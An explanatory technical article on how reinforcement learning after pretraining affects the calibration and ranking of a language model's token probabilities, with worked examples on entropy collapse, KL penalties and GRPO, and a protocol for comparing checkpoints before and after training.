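# Does reinforcement learning make a language model's probabilities unreliable for later training and monitoring?

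## What a model's probabilities are and what they are used for

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one, often three or four characters long. To produce an answer, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Each token in the answer therefore has a probability, which developers use in both training and deployment. In further training, they reward the model for answers to which it gave high probability, so they don't have to find out which answers are right. In deployment, they treat low probability as a warning that an answer may be wrong.

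Both uses assume that the probabilities are related to correctness. In a base model, which has only learned to predict text, they often are. But most models that people use have also gone through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The usual scores don't depend on whether the probabilities stay accurate.

### From tokens to whole answers

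The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens before it:

p(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. The product shrinks fast with length, and 500 tokens at 0.99 each give less than 0.01. To compare answers of different lengths, many researchers take the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. This gives 0.88 for the three tokens and 0.99 for the 500. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that this amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false.

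Wording is a bigger problem than length, because a model can split its probability among several ways of giving the same answer. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" at probability 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The model puts 0.9 on Paris, though no single string gets more than 0.5. The usual measure of spread is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one option has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) over the three strings, but 0.33 over the two meanings. Most of the larger figure therefore comes from uncertainty about phrasing rather than about which city is the capital.

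Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of competing paraphrases, because the model picks from lettered options and its whole answer is one token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, considered this format crucial to the good results they got from large base models. Most real questions don't come with lettered options, so researchers have built several signals that don't need them.

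### Four confidence signals

The confidence signal that takes the least compute is the token probability, or the entropy of the next-token distribution, either averaged over the answer or taken only at the tokens that matter. It requires only one generated answer and no extra prompting. Someone still has to decide which tokens count as the answer, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that such choices change the result even for multiple-choice questions.

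To measure agreement, the developer samples several answers to the same question and reduces each to its content, so that differences in wording don't count. Agreement is the share of answers that have the most common content. It estimates what *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) calls semantic confidence, which is the total probability of all the ways to express the most likely meaning. The paper uses samples drawn at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature would exaggerate the differences between them and inflate the agreement.

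Semantic entropy uses the same samples but looks at the whole spread of meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw ten answers and ask a second model, for pairs of answers, whether each one implies the other given the question. Answers that imply each other go into one group. The probability P(c) of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings, and the semantic entropy is

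SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over the meanings c.

A developer who cannot see token probabilities can estimate P(c) as the share of samples in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this "discrete" version works about as well as the one that uses token probabilities.

If ten samples fall into three meanings in groups of 7, 2 and 1, the agreement is 0.7. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, about 0.80 nats. It would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. If the three samples outside the largest group had each given a different answer, the agreement would still be 0.7 but the semantic entropy would rise to 0.94. The grouping step can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some samples gave a launch date as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. The method put them in separate groups and flagged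 a correct answer.

Stated confidence is a probability of being right that the model writes out, such as "80%". In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model writes its reasoning, then an answer, then a number between 0 and 1 that depends on everything before it. Developers can get stated confidence from any model that follows instructions, and it is often the only signal that a user sees. But the model generates this number as text, so it may not match the model's underlying probabilities. P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues, combines a question about confidence with a direct reading of token probabilities. It shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "True".

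One measure of confidence can't stand in for another without a check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on the same answers from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. On 50 graduate-level science questions, agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), while stated confidence was the best guide to which questions to leave unanswered. With only 50 questions, these differences are well within the noise. The result on 50 competition mathematics problems is more informative. The researchers could extract a stated confidence on only three of them, and it stayed close to 0.92, although the model got nearly all 50 problems wrong.

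### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right, so that 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct. They discriminate if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the scores are. Scores can lose either property and keep the other, and the answers to most practical questions about reinforcement learning depend on which one has gotten worse.

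Three scores are in common use. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in group − mean confidence in group|

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. The score reflects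 both calibration and discrimination.

The table below invents four signals for the same ten answers, of which five are right and five wrong.

| Confidence on the five right answers | Confidence on the five wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0025 |

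A constant 0.50 is perfectly calibrated here but useless for finding the five mistakes. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore warns against reporting ECE alone, because a model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence on every question will have an excellent ECE. The signal that is 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones is poorly calibrated, since it is far too high overall, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

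A constant 0.95 has the same ECE as that signal but is more badly damaged. With some labelled answers, a developer can learn that the signal's 0.85 means "probably wrong" and relabel the numbers, but no relabelling can separate two answers that have the same score. The Brier score isn't a reliable measure of this damage either, since it rates the useless constant 0.50 better than a signal that ranks answers perfectly.

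Not every confidence signal can reasonably be expected to give accurate probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses only AUROC, which measures how well a signal ranks answers, because models often state confidence on a poorly calibrated scale and agreement between samples is coarse (with ten samples, it moves in steps of a tenth). Either signal may therefore rank answers well even if its values are inaccurate. AUROC is reasonable for comparing signals, but it would be a poor basis for a system that treats 0.9 as a 10% chance of error, because adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

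Developers rarely publish any of these scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. The GPT-4 report had included one, but developers dropped the practice in later releases. Anyone who wants to rely on a model's confidence will usually have to measure its calibration themselves.

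### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model is trained on trillions of tokens of text, and the loss at each step is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss is a proper scoring rule, which is, in short, why base models tend to be calibrated. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of models released with every stage and checkpoint, puts base training of the 32-billion-parameter model at about 47 days and everything after it at about nine.

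Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with the same loss on a much smaller set of example conversations. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the main technical change is that the loss is computed only on the response, not on the user's words. SFT teaches the model to answer a question, whereas a base model might continue with a list of further questions.

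The next stage trains the model on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score applies to the whole answer, and there is no longer a correct next token to predict. Developers usually subtract a KL divergence penalty from the score, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it started with. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Its loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model.

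Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgement of preference with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, kept the RLHF objective and swapped the reward model for a function that verifies the answer, so that training maximizes

v(question, answer) − β × KL(model ‖ reference),

where v is the result of the check and β sets the strength of the penalty. The questions have to be ones that a program can mark. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which follows the same recipe, used school and competition mathematics plus instructions whose fulfilment a rule can verify.

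A common algorithm for this stage is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods trained a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect on a question. GRPO estimates it from a group of complete answers, or rollouts, to the same question. Each rollout's reward r becomes an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

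Suppose two of eight rollouts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right rollouts and lowers it in the wrong ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

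In practice, developers vary this order. Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT, DPO and RLVR in sequence for their reasoning model, and also trained a variant by applying RLVR directly to the base model. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1 went through reinforcement learning, another round of SFT, and then reinforcement learning again. For several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, developers trained around ten specialist models and then distilled them into one. The makers of the leading closed models don't publish their full recipes, so outsiders can seldom tell from a model's name which stage last shaped its probabilities.

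### What the two uses demand

When developers use confidence as a reward, the model's own probabilities replace the check on whether an answer is correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts these self-derived rewards into two families. One rewards certainty, for example with the negative of the average token entropy. The other rewards agreement by giving a rollout 1 if its answer matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't. With the ten samples from before, split 7, 2 and 1, the seven get 1 whether or not they are right, and GRPO converts these rewards into advantages of +0.65 for each of the seven and −1.53 for each of the other three. A milder approach leaves the model unchanged and uses confidence only to choose which of several sampled answers to keep.

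Rewarding and selecting both need a signal that ranks answers to the same question. The standard scores don't test this ranking, because they pool answers to different questions. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, with a signal of 0.95 on every answer to an easy question and 0.05 on every answer to a hard one. The signal is perfectly calibrated and has a high AUROC, but it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. As a reward under GRPO it would have no effect, because every rollout in a group would get the same reward.

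A real model's confidence can also be well calibrated but barely distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues used confidence to weight a vote among sampled answers, in nine models on four datasets. Asking the model for a bare 0 or 1 rating gave the best calibration of the methods tested (an ECE of 0.005 after rescaling). But when one right and one wrong answer to the same question were compared, the right one received higher confidence only 52.2% of the time. P(True) had a worse ECE, 0.030, but gave the right answer higher confidence 62.3% of the time. With ten samples per question, a vote weighted by P(True) was as accurate as an unweighted vote over 18.6 samples on average, a 46% reduction in computing. Weighting by the bare rating reduced it by only 10%.

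For a warning in deployment, the confidence ranking has to hold across different questions, because the system usually has one answer to each and must decide which to show, which to withhold and which to send to a search engine or a person. The confidence values also matter, because the operator has to set a threshold. If a signal is 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, its AUROC is perfect, but a monitor that withholds everything below 0.8 would let every wrong answer through. A threshold that worked on one checkpoint can fail in the same way on the next if training has raised all the confidences.

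Semantic entropy also catches only mistakes that show up as uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. If a model has learned a common misconception and gives it in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero, and no threshold will catch the mistake.

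## Why training on rewards changes the probabilities

The pretraining loss penalizes a model whenever its probabilities are too high or too low. The usual reward in reinforcement learning is 1 for a right answer, whether the model gave that answer a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

### Why text prediction favours calibration

Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each question in a large set, but that answer is right for only 60% of them. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a simple adjustment would lower the model's loss. Whenever the top answer has 70%, the adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of it by 0.64, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1, which leaves the top answer with 60%. The part of the loss that comes from choosing between the top answer and everything else falls from −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696 nats per question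 to −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673. Pretraining searches for changes that lower the loss, so it should already have made this one.

Only part of this argument has a full proof. Nakkiran and colleagues consider adjustments that raise or lower the probability of a model's most likely answer by an amount that depends only on how confident the model is. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such adjustment would reduce its loss there. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if such adjustments would reduce its loss only slightly.

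They then assume that pretraining leaves no easy way to improve the model's predictions. This assumption is fairly weak, because the model needn't be the best possible predictor. Theory partly supports it: if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, training somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from those adjustments. The assumption must also hold on each set of test questions separately, not only on average over the pretraining text.

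A language model can change how likely an answer is only by changing its next-token probabilities. To make Paris a less likely answer, it has to lower the probability of starting with "Paris", and also of openings such as "It's" and "The capital", depending on how likely each is to lead to Paris. So the model has to estimate what it will answer before it writes the first token, although it doesn't need to know which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has such estimates throughout the answer, a small addition to the network can compute the adjusted probabilities. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that the model will learn it in training.

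A model can easily estimate how its answers will be distributed when asked for the capital of France. This is much harder for a mathematics problem that takes a page of working, because the model may reach an answer only at the end. The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but not when they reason first. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues added small sets of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained these weights to predict, from a school mathematics question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. Where the predictions were accurate, the original model also tended to be well calibrated.

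Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, so the argument also applies to it. RLHF, DPO and RLVR optimize different objectives, so the link between low loss and calibration no longer applies. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect calibration after these methods, but add that their theory doesn't rule it out.

### Why expected reward favours certainty

Take a set of questions that the model cannot tell apart. The right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. If p is the probability that the model gives to A, then

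average cross-entropy = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The derivative of the loss is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7. The loss is 0.61 nats at p = 0.7, 1.39 nats at p = 0.99, and infinite at p = 1.

Now give the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

expected reward = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

Accuracy rises linearly with p, the probability of answering A, and is highest at p = 1. Raising p from 0.7 to 1 increases accuracy from 58% to 70%, so always answering A is sensible if only the answer counts. But ten samples will then all give A, even though A is wrong for three questions in ten.

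*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the expected accuracy on a question is the sum of the probabilities of all the right responses, so it is linear in the probabilities. A model can therefore spread its probability over the right responses in any way and still earn the full reward. In the example, the reward pushes the model to stop answering B, but it is the same whether the model writes "A" or "It's A". The paper concludes that, without a term that rewards entropy, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single response, but its proof establishes only that one such optimum exists.

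### What the KL penalty changes

With the KL penalty that developers often subtract from the reward, training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference).

To find the optimum, set the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1. This gives reward − β ln(p ÷ p_ref) = constant, or

p(answer) ∝ p_ref(answer) × exp(reward ÷ β).

In the example, A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3, so training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.4 ÷ β). If the reference model is calibrated, with p(A) = 0.7, the optimum is as follows.

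| Penalty strength β | Factor on the odds of A | p(A) | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 0 (no penalty) | no limit | 1 | 0.70 |

A strong penalty limits the overconfidence but also prevents most of the gain in accuracy. It also pulls the model towards the reference, which may not be calibrated. If the reference had started too low, at 0.6, a β of about 0.9 would happen to bring p(A) to 0.7.

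The same formula applies to RLHF, with the reward model's score as the reward. These scores have no natural unit, so the effect depends on the difference between two answers' scores divided by β. At β = 0.1, a difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by about 22,000. "Direct Preference Optimization" derives the DPO loss from this same optimum.

### Why entropy collapses

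The formulas give the end point of training but not how fast a model approaches it. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this speed in 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and programming problems without a KL penalty, and tracked the average entropy of the next-token distribution. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero. In runs of 2,400 steps, the first 200 accounted on average for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

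Across these runs, accuracy R and entropy H fitted a simple curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. When the entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling, b − a. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps for the Qwen2.5 models predicted their accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. Cui and colleagues interpret the curve as a trade of entropy for reward, which ends when the entropy runs out. They also acknowledge that researchers working with other models and data have seen different patterns, so the law may not be universal.

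To explain the fall, they derive an approximation for a single training step:

change in H ≈ −η × Cov(ln p, p × A),

where η is the learning rate, p is the probability of an answer (or a token), A is its advantage, and the covariance is over answers sampled from the model. If probable answers tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the example with p(A) = 0.7, the average reward is 0.58. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, answer A has an average advantage of +0.12 and B has −0.28. The covariance is +0.03, so entropy falls. If B were the right answer for 70% of the questions instead, the covariance would be −0.03 and entropy would rise, at least at first.

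Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was large early in training, which means that the more probable answers to a question tended to be the right ones. They took this as a sign that the model's confidence was well calibrated, but it is more precisely a sign of discrimination. Reinforcement learning will therefore tend to quickly reduce the entropy of a model whose probabilities rank answers well.

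*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) gives a first-order formula in which rewarding a token raises entropy if the token's probability is below exp(−H), where H is the current entropy. In the example this threshold is 0.54, so rewarding A at 0.7 lowers the entropy and rewarding B at 0.3 raises it. The covariance can also stay negative for a while in real training. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives the conditions under which entropy rises in reinforcement learning for agents, so reinforcement learning doesn't always collapse entropy.

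The evidence for the covariance account is mixed. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and treated each whole response as one action, the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, computed the covariance over tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B under five training set-ups and found only weak correlations with the change in entropy. They suspect the correlations are weak because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while developers typically use the AdamW optimizer, which rescales the step for each parameter. The formula probably predicts the direction of entropy over a long run better than the change at any one step.

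Jin and colleagues themselves put most of the blame on tokens with positive advantages. Training raises the probability of such a token and lowers that of all its competitors. Since the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, this concentrates the distribution further. A negative advantage does the reverse. Their experiment separates the two:

| Tokens used in training | Final entropy | Average accuracy on mathematics |
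|---|---|---|
| All | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Only those with advantage ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Only those with advantage ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7% |

The last two models are almost equally accurate, although one has sixty times the entropy of the other. That does not fit well with the idea that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. In another run, Jin and colleagues added a bonus that held entropy near its starting level, and the model ended up slightly more accurate than with ordinary GRPO. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports the converse case, in which a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71% on a standard mathematics test. Total entropy is a poor guide to how well a model performs, even though the curve that Cui and colleagues found describes their own runs well.

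Part of the collapse comes from a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far one batch of data can move a token's probability, typically by cutting off the gradient from a positive advantage once the probability is 20% above its old value. A token at 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never reaches it because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. The limit therefore restricts increases for rare tokens that turned out well, but not for common ones. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy even if the rewards are random, while the matching limit on downward moves raises it. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 20% to 28%, the final entropy was 0.54 instead of 0.018.

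Several papers from 2026 revise this explanation. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when the samples come from the current model, the factor that links a sampled token to a change in entropy averages out to zero, to a first approximation. If every token gets the same reward, likely tokens get many small pushes upwards and rare tokens get a few large ones, and these cancel. In this approximation, sampling and rewarding likely tokens more often isn't enough to lower entropy. The advantages must also tend to be higher for likely tokens, so the account from Jin and colleagues is incomplete without the covariance.

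Random noise can lower entropy even when the pushes on the probabilities cancel on average. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, consider a model that trains repeatedly on its own samples, all with a reward of 1. Its probabilities don't move on average, but each finite batch shifts them a little at random. Suppose p(A) moves from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8 with equal chance. The mean is still 0.7, but the average entropy falls from 0.611 to 0.587 nats, because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls at each such step, provided that entropy is concave along the path of the update. These losses accumulate, so sampling noise alone may cause some of the narrowing.

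Huang and colleagues also show that entropy can fall without any loss of variety among right answers. In an ideal update with a right-or-wrong reward, training multiplies the probability of every right response by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. For a question on which the model is right with probability ρ, total entropy splits into

H = h(ρ) + ρ × H(right) + (1 − ρ) × H(wrong),

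where h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong, and the other terms are the entropies within right and within wrong responses. In their experiments, wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of right ones. Suppose the values are 60 and 20 nats. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, total entropy falls from about 45 to 28 nats although neither group has become any narrower. This accounts for part of the curve that Cui and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues don't think it accounts for everything, because other researchers have reported losses of diversity that a shift from wrong to right responses can't explain.

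### Why correct labels don't prevent overconfidence on new questions

If a model can tell its training questions apart and has learned to answer all of them correctly, a probability of 1 for each correct answer is perfectly calibrated. But this certainty can carry over to questions on which the model is less accurate.

Ma and colleagues argue that this is to be expected. A model's outputs change continuously with its input, so a very large preference for one response on a training question will persist on nearby inputs, even where the right answer is different. For example, altering one number in an arithmetic problem changes the solution but may barely affect the model's certainty. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't prove that overconfidence will spread to any given test set. Continuity guarantees only that the preference persists in some neighbourhood of each training question, which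 could be tiny.

Training on rewards can make a model much more confident without making it much more accurate. In an experiment by Jin and colleagues, making four updates on each batch of rollouts instead of one raised the reward on the training questions and cut entropy, which is lower when the model is more certain, from 0.118 to 0.018. Average accuracy on new problems in the mathematics tests rose only from 44.1% to 45.0%.

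Labels are also bad at correcting a model's confident mistakes. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.95 and the right one has probability 0.05. In a group of eight rollouts, the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.95⁸, or 66%. All the advantages are then zero, so the model learns nothing from the labels in about two groups out of three. This gets worse as entropy falls. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves for a simplified model that the size of the expected gradient is at most twice the entropy of the model's responses. A model with almost no entropy therefore has almost no gradient to change its answers, whether they are right or wrong.

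Training can also inflate the confidence a model states. An ordinary check grades only the answer, not any confidence level the model writes after it, but GRPO gives both the same advantage as the rest of the rollout. If stated confidence ranks answers well at the start, so that "95%" accompanies right answers more often than "60%" does, training will make "95%" more common after all answers, including wrong ones.

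### When the ranking survives

Overconfidence doesn't by itself destroy a ranking. Add a second set of questions to the earlier example, on which A is right 90% of the time, and assume that the model can tell the two sets apart. The optimum under the KL penalty is then:

| Penalty strength β | p(A) where A is right 70% of the time | p(A) where A is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.90 |
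| 1 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.99996 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 1 | 1 |

At β = 0.1 both values are far too high, but the harder questions still get the lower value. A developer with some labelled answers could map 0.992 back to 0.7 and 0.99996 back to 0.9. With no penalty, the two values are the same at the optimum, so the ranking is lost.

A developer can see the small difference at β = 0.1 in token probabilities, but mostly not in agreement among ten samples, because all ten will be A for 92% of the harder questions and practically all of the easier ones. If the model reasons before it answers, the developer can't read the overall probability of A directly from the token probabilities, because it is a sum over an enormous number of possible chains of reasoning. In practice, developers have to estimate it by sampling.

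Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. It usually stops before the optimum, which preserves more of the original differences. But noise, clipping and uneven generalization can raise confidence by different amounts on different questions, which could scramble the order well before every probability reaches 1. Jin and colleagues found that the gap in log probability between right and wrong responses narrowed after GRPO, though a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking.

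Higher confidence can be an improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Such a model is underconfident, and training that concentrates its answers will bring its confidence closer to its accuracy until confidence exceeds accuracy.

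## How to test whether probabilities still track correctness

A developer has to measure how reinforcement learning affected a particular model's calibration and ranking, because theory can't determine it. This means comparing checkpoints from before and after the training, on the same questions and under the same conditions.

### The comparison step by step

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models with one protocol, which adapts easily to a pair of checkpoints:

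1. Collect questions with known answers that neither checkpoint saw in training. Nakkiran and colleagues used 10,000 from each dataset, or the whole dataset if it was smaller.
2. Give both checkpoints the same prompt, starting with five example questions and answers in the desired format, which base models need.
3. Sample 50 answers to each question at temperature 1.
4. Group the answers by meaning. The protocol first reduces each answer to a short form. Outside mathematics, a second model then judges whether two short forms mean the same thing, as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" do.
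5. Take the share of the largest group as the confidence, and mark that group's answer right or wrong.
6. Report accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence.

This protocol measures calibration only, so the developer should add AUROC, a separate score for overconfidence, and uncertainty intervals.

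Drawing fifty samples helps because small samples overstate the model's confidence. If a model splits its probability evenly between two answers, the more common answer will make up 62% of ten samples on average, but only 56% of fifty. Fifty samples may take too much compute for models that reason at length. The developer can then draw fewer, as long as both checkpoints get the same number.

### Choosing the checkpoints and the questions

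The "before" checkpoint should be the last one saved before reinforcement learning began, which may not be the one labeled "base". The model that Ma and colleagues call "Base" is Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained, so their comparison shows only what further reinforcement learning added. Testing the pretrained base model and the SFT checkpoint as well makes it possible to separate the effects of each training stage.

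Overlap between training and test problems is easy to miss because developers often generate training problems from existing benchmarks. About 16% of the problems in OpenMathInstruct-2, a large mathematics collection, derive from the school mathematics test GSM8K. A model trained on that collection may answer GSM8K problems confidently and correctly because the collection contains close copies of them.

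Results on mathematics may not carry over to factual questions. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) used token entropy to detect a 14-billion-parameter model's mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.72 on GSM8K's math problems but 0.52, barely above chance, on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. TruthfulQA is unusually harsh, and Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't expect even a base model to be calibrated on it. The test questions should resemble the ones the system will face, and the results should include a separate score for each topic, because good calibration overall can hide bad calibration on some topics.

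### Settings that imitate the effects of training

A low sampling temperature looks a lot like entropy collapse. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, sampling at temperature 0.3 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06 without any training. Liu sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question from one post-trained model. All ten had the same meaning on 62% of questions at temperature 0.3, 40% at 1 and 38% at 1.5. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that instruction tuning and lowering the temperature both reduce entropy and raise the prediction loss, so these two measures can't distinguish the effects of tuning from those of temperature.

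Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 95%. The same top-p setting cuts more from a confident model, which skews comparisons between checkpoints. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers for five rounds, without reinforcement learning. A 95% cut-off preserved 81% of the original model's entropy but only 64% of the final model's. Comparisons between checkpoints should therefore use temperature 1 with no cut-off. Ma and colleagues used the model's official settings, a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. Those settings are right for testing how a signal will behave in use, but they exaggerate how confident training has made the model.

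Reasoning before answering also changes calibration by itself. It made the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested underconfident on mathematics, but it can improve calibration in a chat model. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the model's calibration error (a root-mean-square version of ECE) fell from 0.271 to 0.212.

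Comparing a base model that answers directly with an RLVR model that reasons mixes the effect of RLVR with the effect of reasoning. To separate them, developers should test both checkpoints in both formats. Some models reason even when the prompt asks for one word, so Nakkiran and colleagues dropped "one-word" mathematics answers longer than 15 characters. If this filter removes many more answers from one checkpoint than the other, the two are being compared on different sets of questions.

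### Errors in grouping and marking

How much a model's answers seem to agree can depend on the method used to group them. When Liu grouped the ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions by overlap in wording, all ten fell into one group for 40% of the questions. Grouping by embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, raised this to 79%. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that merging answers with different meanings makes uncertainty look lower than it is. Splitting paraphrases into separate groups makes it look higher.

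These errors don't cancel out between checkpoints, because reinforcement learning often changes how a model writes. If the later checkpoint words its answers more uniformly, a tool that tends to put paraphrases in separate groups will measure more agreement, even if the content varies as much as before. I would be reluctant to trust a change in agreement unless a second grouping tool reproduces it and it holds up when about a hundred pairs of answers from each checkpoint are checked by hand.

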